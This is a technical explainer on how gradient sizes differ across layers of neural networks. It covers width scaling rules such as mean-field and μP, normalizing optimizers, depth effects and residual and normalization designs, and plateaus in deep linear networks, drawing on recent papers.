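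The numbers are exact if the network has a single input equal to 1, a target of 0 and all its weights equal to 1. Every hidden value and the output are then 1, and so is the residual. At m = 1,000 the gradients are:

| Layer | Number of weights | Each derivative | Norm of the layer's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Middle | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Outer | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

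The norm of a layer's gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A single middle derivative is 1,000 times smaller than an outer one, but the middle layer has 1,000 times as many, so its norm is only about 32 times smaller (a factor of √m). With one learning rate for all layers, each layer's contribution to the change in the output is proportional to the square of its norm, so the middle layer would contribute a thousandth as much as either of the others and would be practically frozen at large widths. The mean-field learning rates of m, m² and m correct for this, and each weight then moves by an amount of order one.

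This gap first appears with a second hidden layer. A two-layer network has output (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), and the derivatives for both aⱼ and wⱼ have a single factor of 1/m, so one learning rate proportional to m suits both layers. *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (2019) gives a rate of about 1/(NN′) for the evolution of weights that join hidden layers of unequal widths N and N′. It notes that this strongly suggests separate time scales for different layers, and that other mean-field analyses rescale the training of the first and last layers to make the time scales match.

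These estimates assume that the averages do not cancel, which is true when all the weights are 1. If the weights start at random with mean zero, z₂ⱼ is an average of terms with random signs, so its size is only about 1/√m. In a ReLU network the outer derivatives shrink by the same factor, to about 1/(m√m). The bracket in the first-layer formula also shrinks to about 1/√m. The middle derivative contains no average and stays at 1/m². At the start of training, single entries of the middle and outer derivatives therefore differ by a factor of √m, or 32 at a width of 1,000, and the three norms are about equal. The full gap opens once training has aligned the weights enough for the averages to reach order one. Hajjar and colleagues calculate that a first step with specially enlarged learning rates is enough for this. The initial cancellation compounds with more middle layers, and in very wide networks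 of four or more layers it prevents learning under the standard mean-field rates.

### Equal norms, unequal entries

Under the other two scalings, the layers' gradient norms in the common form are of the same order. With kernel scaling, the derivatives are about 1/√m for the first and outer layers and 1/m for the middle one. After accounting for the number of weights, all three norms are of order one. With μP, the derivatives are about 1/m for the first and outer layers and 1/(m√m) for the middle one, and all three norms are about 1/√m. This is why a single learning rate works for all the layers in those rows of the table.

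*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) derives these sizes from a three-layer linear network, the smallest that has all three types of layer. It also lists several versions of μP that train identically. In the version without multipliers, the trainable weights in the first, middle and outer layers start at about 1, 1/√m and 1/m, and their learning rates under stochastic gradient descent are proportional to m, 1 and 1/m. At a width of 1,000, the first layer's rate is therefore a million times the outer layer's. Another version uses the same rate for every layer. Without multipliers, the outer layer's derivatives are of order one and the inner layers' are about 1/m.

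### Optimizers that normalize the update

Most large networks are trained with optimizers that discard some or all of the gradient's size. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies by the learning rate. Dividing all of a weight's gradients by a million leaves its update unchanged, so middle weights move as far in one step as outer weights do.

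In a network with mean-field multipliers, Adam's normalization removes the gap, so one learning rate suits all three layers. However, Adam adds a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At a width m of 10,000, a derivative of 1/m² in the middle layer is also about 10⁻⁸, so the normalization would start to fail.

Practical networks usually have no such multipliers. Adam makes the size of their gradients irrelevant, but width still affects the learning rate each layer needs. If each incoming weight of a second-layer neuron moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, the neuron's weighted sum moves by about mη, because it has m inputs. A first-layer neuron has d inputs, regardless of the width. The middle and outer layers therefore need learning rates proportional to 1/m, while the first layer's can stay constant, which is the μP rule for Adam.

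Other optimizers work on whole layers. *LionVote* (2026) describes an early one, LARS, which multiplies each layer's learning rate by the ratio of the norm of its weights to the norm of its gradient. In the example with all weights equal to 1, this ratio is 31.6/0.0316 = 1,000 for the outer layer and 1,000/0.001 = 1,000,000 for the middle one. These are m and m², so LARS would produce the mean-field learning rates without anyone deriving them.

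Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the gradient of a hidden layer as a matrix. A matrix can stretch different directions by different amounts, called singular values. Muon sets all the nonzero ones to about 1, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect the step. Muon normally handles only the hidden matrices and leaves the first layer, the outer layer and the biases to AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay.

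Scion extends the approach to every layer, with a different normalization for each type. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. For the input layer, Scion rescales each column of the gradient to a fixed size. For hidden layers, it applies Muon's normalization, with an added factor for non-square matrices. For the output layer, it rescales each row and divides by the number of inputs, which is the 1/m of the μP rule.

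### Learning-rate transfer and the embedding layer

When the layers are scaled correctly, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also the best for a wide one. This is called learning-rate transfer, and it lets developers tune a small model and skip a compute-intensive search on the large one. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) shows the effect in language models of fixed depth. Under μP, the best rate for a model with 0.24 billion parameters was still the best at two, four and eight times the width, up to 8.02 billion parameters. Under the standard parameterization, the best rate shifted as the width grew.

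To find which part of μP is responsible, Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with AdamW. A transformer's first layer is the embedding, a table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of m numbers. Looking up a row involves no sum over the width, so μP keeps the embedding's learning rate constant as the width grows. In their convention, the standard parameterization makes every layer's learning rate proportional to 1/m.

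The other three differences are that μP starts the outer weights smaller, keeps the learning rate of the normalization layers constant, and scales the attention scores, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another, by a different power. Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with all 16 combinations of the four differences, at widths from 128 to 2,048, with 12 transformer blocks and up to about a billion parameters. The main runs took 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

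They then fitted a formula that predicts the final loss from the width and the learning rate. The prediction error was about three times larger for the standard parameterization than for μP, because training was often unstable near the best learning rate. Keeping the embedding's learning rate constant was enough on its own to make the standard parameterization match μP. Making the opposite change to μP made training unstable again. The disputed factor of m makes a 16-fold difference to the embedding's learning rate between the narrowest and widest models.

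The initial size of the outer weights, by contrast, had a negligible effect in most combinations. The remaining two changes did not help on their own. Adding μP's attention scale to the standard parameterization made transfer more fragile, as did removing it from μP. Raising the learning rate of the normalization layers made the standard parameterization's prediction error about ten times larger.

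In further runs, the embedding's learning rate mattered most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a μP run, the loss ended about 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the gap was larger when they lowered it earlier. The result also held in convolutional networks trained on small images, where raising the first layer's learning rate removed most of the drift in the best learning rate, while shrinking the initial outer weights had little effect.

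Their explanation depends on the position of the layers. Only an update to the first layer can change the first hidden features, so no other update can make up for a wrong learning rate there. The output changes because the outer weights move, because the features move, and because the two movements multiply each other. The initial outer weights affect only one of these contributions. The explanation accounts for slow learning when the embedding's learning rate is too low, but not for the instability, which Kalra and Barkeshli find counterintuitive. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed, and the language-model runs used one dataset and one depth.

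μP's success is itself only partly explained. Its derivation holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, but in the usual recipe for efficient training the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width. It also ignores warmup, the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of a run. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, transfer under μP was unreliable when warmup took up only 1 to 5% of training.

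The derivation also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the features they multiply. Everett and colleagues measured this alignment in 2024 and found it far from complete. If alignment is only partial, m changes add up to less than m times one change, and the best learning rate should fall more slowly than 1/m. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found partial alignment in transformers that rescale their weights to a fixed length before every step. They chose a rule halfway between those for random and full alignment, with hidden and output learning rates proportional to m^(−3/4). For a model 16 times wider, this rule divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 8, while μP divides it by 16. In 12-layer models trained on about 21 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly across widths under the new rule,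 somewhat better than under μP.

### Tuning each group of layers

Width rules set how learning rates change with the width m, but not the constants that multiply them. Filatov and colleagues measured these constants for the Scion optimizer. They trained a language model with 69 million parameters on 8.6 billion tokens, in batches of 128 sequences, and tried nine learning rates for each of three groups: the input embedding, the hidden layers and the output layer. The best tenth of the runs had losses between 4.11 and 4.18, and the rest ranged up to 4.76. Using the same rate for all three groups did as well as the best combinations, within the uncertainty. The loss was most sensitive to the output layer's rate, followed by the hidden layers' rate and then the embedding's.

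In a second set of runs, Filatov and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences, gave the input and output layers the same learning rate, and varied the amount of data. The best learning rate for the hidden layers was always one eighth of that shared rate. They report that tuning the learning rate separately for each group of layers lowers the loss by up to 6%.

The hidden layers take the lower rate, although the paper is inconsistent about this. The abstract, the list of contributions and the caption of the relevant plot all assign the factor of 1/8 to the hidden layers. One summary instead gives the ratio of input to output to hidden rates as 1 : 1/8 : 1, which would assign it to the output layer. The input and output rates were equal in every run, so the summary must have its labels in the wrong order.

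The 6% is best read as an upper limit. It comes from one small model, and at 128, the best batch size for 8.6 billion tokens, a uniform rate did about as well as any other. The factor of one eighth is unrelated to the 1/m gap between raw gradients. Scion already removes the gradient's size and builds in the width rules, so this factor is a constant that remains after both corrections. Filatov and colleagues did not test whether it stays the same in wider models.

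Muon leaves some layers to AdamW, and measurements disagree about how much those layers' learning rate matters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) varied this rate from 0.5 to 2.8 times its tuned value in models with 60 million parameters. The loss changed by at most 0.021, while Muon's advantage over AdamW was 0.03 to 0.20. *AF-Muon* (2026) started from the reference recipe's rates of 0.02 for the hidden matrices and 0.0003 for the rest. Raising the second rate substantially narrowed Muon's deficit against a competing optimizer. *MuonIO* (2026) tuned the embedding and output layers' rates separately in a model with 60 million parameters, and chose 0.04 for the embedding layer and 0.02 for the output layer. In its plain Muon baseline, the highest rate it tried for those layers was 0.001.

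The starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Changing an already tuned rate by a factor of two or three does little harm, but the reference value of 0.0003 may be far too low. The models also differ in structure. In *AF-Muon*, the embedding and output layers share one matrix, as they do in many language models. Kalra and Barkeshli show that this creates a conflict under μP, which requires initial weights of order one in the first layer and about 1/m in the outer layer. A single matrix can satisfy both requirements only if the network multiplies its output by 1/m.

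## How depth shrinks or enlarges the gradients of early layers

Width changes a layer's gradient by a power of m, which a suitable learning rate can undo. Depth can change it exponentially, because the backward signal passes through one more matrix for every layer added. In a network with k hidden layers, the backward signal of the first one is

b₁ = D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ D₃ ⋯ Wₖᵀ Dₖ a

Here Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes σ′(zᵢ). The product DᵢWᵢ is the Jacobian of layer i, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs hᵢ with respect to its inputs hᵢ₋₁. The first layer's gradient therefore contains the Jacobian of every hidden layer above it, followed by the outer weights. In a two-layer network, the gradient contains the outer weights but no such Jacobians, and a three-layer network adds one. If there are fifty Jacobians and each scales the gradient by slightly more than 1, or each by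 slightly less, the effect compounds.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an activation function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is greatest at z = 0, where it is 0.25. In a chain of sigmoid neurons joined by weights of 1, ten layers therefore shrink the backward signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. The actual factor is nearer three million, because the neurons' outputs settle around 0.66, where the slope is about 0.22. Larger weights don't reliably solve this. A weight of 4 cancels the slope of 0.25 at z = 0, but it also pushes z away from zero, and at z = 2 the slope is only 0.105.

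If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5 instead, ten layers enlarge it about 58-fold and fifty layers about 640 million-fold.

These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems, and both make it hard to find one learning rate that works for the whole network. A layer's contribution to the change in the output is proportional to the square of its gradient's norm, so a gradient a million times smaller means a contribution a trillion times smaller.

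In his 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter identified vanishing gradients as the reason early attempts to train deep networks had failed. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio proposed choosing the initial weights so that signals keep their size both forward and backward through the network, and Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the rule to ReLU in 2015. In their paper on residual networks, they described the problem as "largely addressed by normalized initialization and intermediate normalization layers". That was too optimistic, as Philipp, Song and Carbonell argue in *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017).

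### Initial weights that preserve the signal

Suppose every hidden layer has m neurons, and the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance s². A weighted sum adds m terms, so its mean square is ms² times that of the inputs. ReLU then halves the mean square, because it zeroes about half of the sums. Each backward signal is also a sum of m random terms, and half of the ReLU slopes are zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square by ms²/2 in both directions. He initialization sets s² = 2/m, which keeps the mean square constant across layers.

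The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of about 1 near zero, so the rule there is s² = 1/m. With ReLU, this value would halve the mean square at every layer and make the signal 34 million times smaller after fifty layers. When neighbouring layers differ in width, s² should be one over the number of inputs for the forward pass and one over the number of outputs for the backward pass. Glorot and Bengio compromise by using one over the average of the two numbers.

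The calculation assumes random weights, so its result may not hold once training changes them. It also covers only the average size of the signal. In a wide ReLU network with He's initialization, the features of two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after the first layer and about 0.87 after the tenth. Very deep layers therefore receive nearly the same features for every input. Philipp and colleagues call this the collapsing domain problem. They find that it can arise in networks whose gradients do not explode, and that it can harm training at least as much as exploding gradients do.

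### Normalization layers

A normalization layer rescales signals during training as well as at the start. Batch normalization gives each neuron's weighted sum mean 0 and variance 1 over the examples in a batch. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) does the same over all the neurons of a layer, separately for each example. Both stop the forward signal from growing or shrinking, but the backward signal may still do so.

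In a ReLU network, the backward signal keeps its size under layer normalization but grows under batch normalization. If the weighted sums have variance 1, the ReLU outputs have a mean square of 0.5. Layer normalization divides the next layer's sums by their spread across neurons, whose square is ms² × 0.5. The backward signal's mean square is multiplied by ms² × 0.5 and divided by the same number, so it stays constant. Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's mean over the batch before dividing by the spread, so the spread depends on the variance of the ReLU outputs, which is only about 0.34. The backward signal's mean square then grows by a factor of 0.5/0.34 ≈ 1.47 per layer, and its length by about 1.21. Over fifty layers, the length grows by a factor of about 14,000. This estimate assumes wide layers and large batches.

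Philipp and colleagues measured the effect in networks with 50 layers of 100 neurons. Raw gradient sizes depend on how a network is parameterized, so they instead measured the relative change in the error caused by a small relative change in one layer's outputs. This ratio does not change when a layer's weights are rescaled. The ratio grew almost perfectly exponentially towards the input in four architectures: batch normalization with ReLU, batch normalization with tanh, layer normalization with tanh, and SELU, an activation function designed to keep signals at a constant size. It did not explode with plain ReLU, plain tanh, or layer normalization with ReLU.

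Philipp and colleagues argue that neither Adam nor a separate learning rate for each layer solves this problem, because a gradient is useful only while the loss is roughly linear in the weights, and that region shrinks as the ratio grows. They trained the four exploding architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a step size tuned for each layer. Early layers still needed smaller updates relative to their weights, and the networks with larger initial ratios ended with larger training errors.

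They also prove a lower bound on training time. If the ratio grows by a factor r per layer, the number of updates needed before λ layers adapt jointly is at least proportional to r^(λ/4). With r = 1.21 and λ = 50, r^(λ/4) is only about 11, far less than the 14,000-fold growth in the ratio, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. However, the experiments cover narrow networks without skip connections, which few people would now train at that depth.

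### Residual connections

A residual network adds each block's output to its input instead of replacing the input:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ)

The skip connection adds the block's input xᵢ to Fᵢ(xᵢ), so the block's Jacobian is I + Jᵢ, where I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ is the Jacobian of Fᵢ. Multiplying out N such factors gives 2ᴺ terms. One of them is the identity, which carries the backward signal to the first block unchanged.

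Gradients can vanish even in a residual network, although textbook accounts often conclude that they cannot. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which the other terms cancel the identity term. If the blocks alternately add and subtract a fraction c of their input, each pair multiplies the signal by (1 + c)(1 − c) = 1 − c². With c = 0.5, twenty blocks shrink the signal to about 6% of its original size.

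Skip connections reliably weaken each block's effect. Philipp and colleagues derive this from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a block alone would multiply their ratio by r, and its output is as long as its input and at right angles to it. With the skip connection, the squared lengths add in both the forward and backward passes, so the factor becomes √((1 + r²)/2). For r = 1.21 this is about 1.11, so fifty blocks enlarge the ratio about 190-fold instead of 14,000-fold.

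Residual connections reduce a network's effective depth. If every Jᵢ is small, terms that contain many of them are negligible, and the gradient comes mostly from paths through a few blocks. Veit and colleagues argued in 2016 that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallower networks for this reason. The forward signal can still explode. If each block's output is as large as its input and uncorrelated with it, the mean square of x doubles at every block.

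### Dividing each block by a power of the depth

The usual way to limit this growth is to multiply every block's output by a small number α before adding it to x. Each block then multiplies the mean square of x by 1 + α². With N blocks and α = 1/√N, the total growth is (1 + 1/N)ᴺ, which never exceeds e ≈ 2.72. If α shrank more slowly with depth, the signal would grow without bound as N increased.

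Training imposes a second condition, which is that the change in each block's contribution should be of order 1/N. The blocks' initial contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, but gradient descent changes all the blocks to move the output in the same direction, so these changes add up. A block with one weight matrix can meet both conditions if α is 1/√N and each update changes W by about 1/√N of its size. This rule is called Depth-μP, and it extends μP from width to depth.

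Blocks in real networks usually contain at least two matrices. If a block computes W₂W₁x, one update changes its contribution by

α (ΔW₂ W₁ + W₂ ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ ΔW₁) x

With N = 100 and initial weights of size 1, Depth-μP sets α and the size of both updates to 0.1. Each of the first two terms is then 0.01 per block, which adds up to 1 across all 100 blocks. The third is 0.001 per block, or 0.1 in total, and with 10,000 blocks its total would be only 0.01. So as depth grows, each block's response to changes in its own weights gets closer to linear. Keeping all three terms at 1/N per block requires α = 1/N and updates as large as the weights, a rule called CompleteP.

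Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, turn this reasoning into a general condition. They measure a matrix's size by the most it can stretch an input, adjusted for the numbers of rows and columns. For two-matrix blocks, α times the product of the two matrices' sizes must be of order 1/N, and this must still hold when either matrix, or both, is replaced by its update. Blocks with three or more matrices lead to the same rule. One-matrix blocks have no product of updates, so the condition allows either 1/√N or 1/N.

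Because the condition doesn't mention an optimizer, Zheng and colleagues can translate it into learning rates for nine of them, including stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Muon. For the normalized transformers of Shigida and colleagues, the two rules differ as follows when the network becomes deeper by a factor q:

| Rule | Block multiplier α | Learning rate of hidden matrices |
|---|---|---|
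| Depth-μP | divide by √q | divide by √q |
| CompleteP | divide by q | unchanged |

Zheng and colleagues found that, under CompleteP, features in GPT-2-style language models kept changing by a stable amount and the best learning rate carried over as width and depth grew. Depth-μP and the standard parameterization often lacked at least one of these properties. The derivation covers one update of a linear residual network. Extending it to nonlinear networks and several steps requires further assumptions, including that the blocks' changes add up in full.

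Other experiments disagree about 1/√N. Shigida and colleagues report that Dey and colleagues saw the learning rate transfer across depth with 1/N but not with 1/√N, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw it transfer with both. Nobody seems to dispute that 1/N works, but a possible drawback is that the blocks' random initial contributions add up to only about √N × 1/N, or 0.1 for a hundred blocks. Yang and colleagues prefer 1/√N for one-matrix blocks because it keeps the features of different layers more diverse.

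### Forward and backward weights at infinite depth

The 1/√N multiplier also simplifies the theory of feature learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan needed the terms A and B because the backward pass reuses the forward matrices, so the backward signals are correlated with the features.

In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove that this correlation fades with depth in residual networks with one-matrix blocks under Depth-μP. They compare the real backward pass with one that uses an independent copy of the initial weights. Before training, the mean squared difference between the two is at most of order 1/m at width m, regardless of depth, but after one update, part of the difference remains even at infinite width.

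An update to one of the N blocks changes the features by about 1/N. Part of that change depends on the next block's transposed matrix, which contributes a factor of 1/√N. The forward pass then multiplies this part by the same matrix, which contributes another 1/√N. The term produced by using the matrix in both passes is of order 1/N² per block and 1/N over the whole network, whereas the main effect of the updates totals order one. In a very deep network, one can therefore treat the forward and backward weights as independent, and the network still learns features.

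Yao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128. They trained some networks normally and others with an independent copy of the initial weights in the backward pass. Under Depth-μP, the two loss curves nearly coincided even at moderate depth. The curves differed in residual networks without the 1/√N factor and in networks without skip connections, where gradients vanished.

The theorem takes the width to infinity first and then the depth, for a fixed number of updates that each use one example. It also assumes that the limiting equations have a solution and that their covariances never degenerate. It doesn't cover blocks with two matrices or adaptive optimizers, so we can't yet conclude much from it about transformers.

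### Gradient norms by layer in transformers

Each layer of a transformer has two residual blocks: attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The original design of 2017 normalizes after each addition (Post-LN), while most current language models normalize only the block's input (Pre-LN):

Post-LN: xᵢ₊₁ = LN(xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ))

Pre-LN: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Fᵢ(LN(xᵢ))

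In Post-LN, the backward signal passes through the Jacobian of a normalization at every block, and no bare identity term remains. Emadi trained both designs with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, using three random seeds each. The norms below are those of the weight gradients in each layer after 2,000 updates, or 131 million tokens. The Pre-LN norms are from one seed, and the Pre-LN loss is the mean of all three.

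| Run | Early layers | Last layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 0.15 in the first, then 0.02–0.06 | 0.02–0.06 | 4.51 |
| Post-LN, the seed that learned | 0.023 on average in the first 30 | 0.14–0.20 | 4.98 |
| Post-LN, the two seeds that stalled | at most 0.000007 in the first 34 | 0.04 in the last | 7.67 |

In the stalled runs, the gradients of the early layers were more than 5,000 times smaller than the last layer's. An early-layer gradient norm of 0.000007, spread over about 20 million weights, is roughly 10⁻⁹ per weight. That is below the 10⁻⁸ that Adam usually adds to its denominator, so Adam would only partly compensate for the small gradients. These measurements come from very early training at a single model size, and Emadi does not claim that they identify the cause.

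A popular explanation for shrinking gradients in Post-LN networks considers only the gradient that flows through the skip connections, leaving out the gradient that flows back through the blocks themselves. If xᵢ and Fᵢ(xᵢ) are equally large and unrelated, their sum is √2 times as large as either, and normalization divides by √2. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) concludes that the gradient shrinks by a factor of √2 at every block. Over the 72 blocks of a 36-layer model, it would shrink by a factor of about 70 billion. In the Post-LN run that learned, the last layers' gradients were only six to nine times larger than the early average. The two quantities are not quite the same, but the gap between them is enormous.

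Vanishing on the scale of the stalled runs seems to need a further cause. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) prove that layer normalization multiplies the backward signal by at most its largest gain (a learned multiplier) divided by the standard deviation of its inputs. If those inputs grow during training, every block may start to shrink the gradient.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, observed the gradients of early layers shrinking in a 48-layer model with 180 million parameters. The model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644. The vectors for different tokens became nearly identical, and the values entering the normalizations grew sharply. Within about ten steps, the gradients of the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those of the later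 layers changed much less. The early layers' gradients were then too small to make the vectors distinct again, and the loss stayed near that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Random attention weights roughly average over the preceding tokens, which makes the vectors more alike from the start. Why the collapse begins at a particular step remains unexplained.

Pre-LN has a milder imbalance in the opposite direction. At the start of training, each block adds an output of similar size, so the mean square of x grows in proportion to the number of blocks passed. Normalization divides the Jacobian of the i-th block by about √i, so the squared backward signal grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/i as it passes through that block. Over N blocks these factors multiply to N + 1, so the first block's signal is about √N times the last one's, or 8.5 times for 72 blocks. *Peri-LN*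 (Kim et al., 2025) reports gradients that grow towards the input in an untrained Pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the matching Post-LN model, they shrank towards the input by the end of training. *Mix-LN* (Li et al., 2024) reports both patterns at the beginning of training.

The growth of x is also Pre-LN's main remaining weakness, because each later block changes x by a smaller fraction. Kim and colleagues found that training turns the roughly linear growth of x's variance into exponential growth. Their remedy, Peri-LN, also normalizes each block's output. It made gradients more even and lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.29 to 3.18.

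Chen and Wei went back to Post-LN and changed its skip connection by multiplying xᵢ by the number of blocks N before the addition. The factor per block becomes N/√(N² + 1), and the product over all the blocks tends to 1 as N grows. Because the normalization removes any common factor, this amounts to dividing each block's contribution by N, as CompleteP does. Chen and Wei trained models with more than 1,000 blocks this way and report better results than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

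Trochelmann and colleagues could not reproduce that advantage. They tuned the learning rate for each design and compared the designs by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Pre-LN with GPT-2's scaled-down initial weights reached 20.24, Chen and Wei's design 20.32, Peri-LN 21.37 and plain Post-LN 24.81. Their own method reached 19.08. It also divides each block by the number of blocks, and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance entering a normalization exceeds 1. Without the penalty, training was stable at first but later became unstable.

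## How the layers' gradients depend on each other during training

Each layer's gradient contains the weights of the other layers, so as one layer's weights change, so does the speed at which the others learn. This is easiest to see in linear networks, which have no activation slopes. Only weights enter their backward signals, and simple cases have exact solutions.

For a linear network with three weight matrices, whose output is W₃W₂W₁x, Saxe and colleagues obtain gradient flow equations of this form:

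dW₁/dt = (W₃W₂)ᵀ E

dW₂/dt = W₃ᵀ E W₁ᵀ

dW₃/dt = E (W₂W₁)ᵀ

Here E = C − W₃W₂W₁, where C is the matrix of correlations between the targets and the inputs. The equations assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so E is the part of the correlations that the network has yet to learn. Each layer's weights change at a rate equal to this shared error multiplied by all the other layers.

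### The growth of one mode

A singular value decomposition splits C into modes. Each mode pairs one direction among the inputs with one direction among the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two correlate. If the initial weight matrices line up with these directions, the modes evolve independently, and a single number per layer describes each one. The loss for one mode of a network with ℓ layers is

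½ (s − w₁w₂⋯w_ℓ)²

With two layers and equal weights, the product u = w₁w₂ obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), where s is the strength of the mode being learned. The product follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value u₀ and reaches half of s at time (1/(2s)) ln(s/u₀ − 1). If both weights start at 0.01, a mode of strength 1 is half learned after 4.6 time units and a mode of strength 0.5 after 8.5. The rise from 10% to 90% of s takes only 2.2/s, so most of the time passes before any visible progress.

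Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations that started from small random weights, which are not aligned with the modes. The curves still matched the simulations reasonably well, even for a tanh network on the same task, although the researchers expect the nonlinear result to depend on the task.

### Plateaus and the curvature at zero

With ℓ equal weights, each one obeys dw/dt = w^(ℓ−1) (s − w^ℓ). While w is small, the bracket is close to s and the growth rate is about s·w^(ℓ−1). For s = 1, this growth term alone gives the following times for a weight to reach 1:

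| Layers | Early growth rate | Time from 0.01 | Time from 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | w | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | w² | 99 | 199 |
| 4 | w³ | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the initial weights barely increases the training time of a two-layer network, but it doubles the training time with three layers and quadruples it with four. In the three-layer network that starts at 0.01, the weights have only doubled after 50 time units. They reach 0.1 after 90 units, then grow tenfold to 1 in the last nine.

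Depth changes how the weights grow from near zero because it changes the shape of the loss there. For two layers, the loss near zero is about ½s² − s·w₁w₂, which curves downward along the direction w₁ = w₂. The slope along this direction grows in proportion to the distance from zero, so the weights grow exponentially. For three layers, the loss is about ½s² − s·w₁w₂w₃. All its second derivatives are zero when the weights are zero, so the slope grows only with the square of the distance.

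Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that in linear networks of any depth, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is global and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in others. In two-layer networks, every saddle has a direction of downward curvature, but deeper networks also have saddles without one, such as the point where all the weights are zero.

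The loss is this flat only when several layers are small at the same time. If w₃ starts at 1 and the other two weights start at 0.01, the loss near the start is about ½s² − s·w₁w₂, as in a two-layer network. The growth term then takes w₁ and w₂ to 1 in about 4.4 time units instead of 99.

### Learning in stages

Modes of different strengths leave the plateau at different times, and depth widens the gap between them. For example, one mode might have strength 1 and another 0.5, with all weights starting at 0.01. When the stronger mode's weights reach 1, the weaker mode's weights have grown to 0.1 in a two-layer network but only to about 0.02 in a three-layer one. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each.

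Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, connect these plateaus to narrower networks. If a narrow network's gradient is zero at some setting of its weights, adding a hidden neuron with zero incoming and outgoing weights leaves both the function and the zero gradient unchanged, at least for activations such as ReLU that map zero to zero. A wide network therefore has the stopping points (points where the gradient is zero) of all narrower ones, usually as saddles. During a plateau, the wide network computes roughly what a network with one, two or three hidden neurons could compute, before moving to the next saddle. The result about stopping points covers deep networks, convolutional networks and attention layers.

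Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why a network adds neurons or modes one at a time. Two-layer linear networks do this because some modes are stronger than others. When hidden units are quadratic in their weights, as in a simplified form of attention, the cause is random differences in the units' starting sizes. The size v of such a unit grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so if one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the second has reached only 0.0099 when the first reaches 1.

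The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting sizes closer together, but widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network, but not in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

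Some networks do not learn in such stages. A linear network with a single output needs only one effective hidden neuron, so its training does not pass through a sequence of saddles. Tanh networks probably do not learn in stages in general either. The analysis is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture and simulations, including one in which a three-layer linear network learned one mode after another. They leave open which layers of a deep network gain the additional units at each stage.

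### Starting points that avoid the plateau

The plateau can become extremely long in a deep chain of single weights. Shamir proved in 2019 that when gradient descent starts from standard random weights in such a chain, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with depth. The product of fifty draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 10⁻¹⁴, and in a chain of fifty weights, each weight's gradient contains the product of the other 49.

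This theorem concerns layers with a single neuron. In wide layers, suitably scaled initial weights keep the typical signal at a constant size. Saxe and colleagues show that a deep network with Gaussian initial weights still learns slowly along most directions, because a product of many Gaussian random matrices stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because their products preserve the length of every vector.

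In experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the linear networks had up to 99 layers of weights and 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. With the learning rate tuned for each depth, deeper networks needed more training steps when the starting weights were Gaussian, but not when they were orthogonal.

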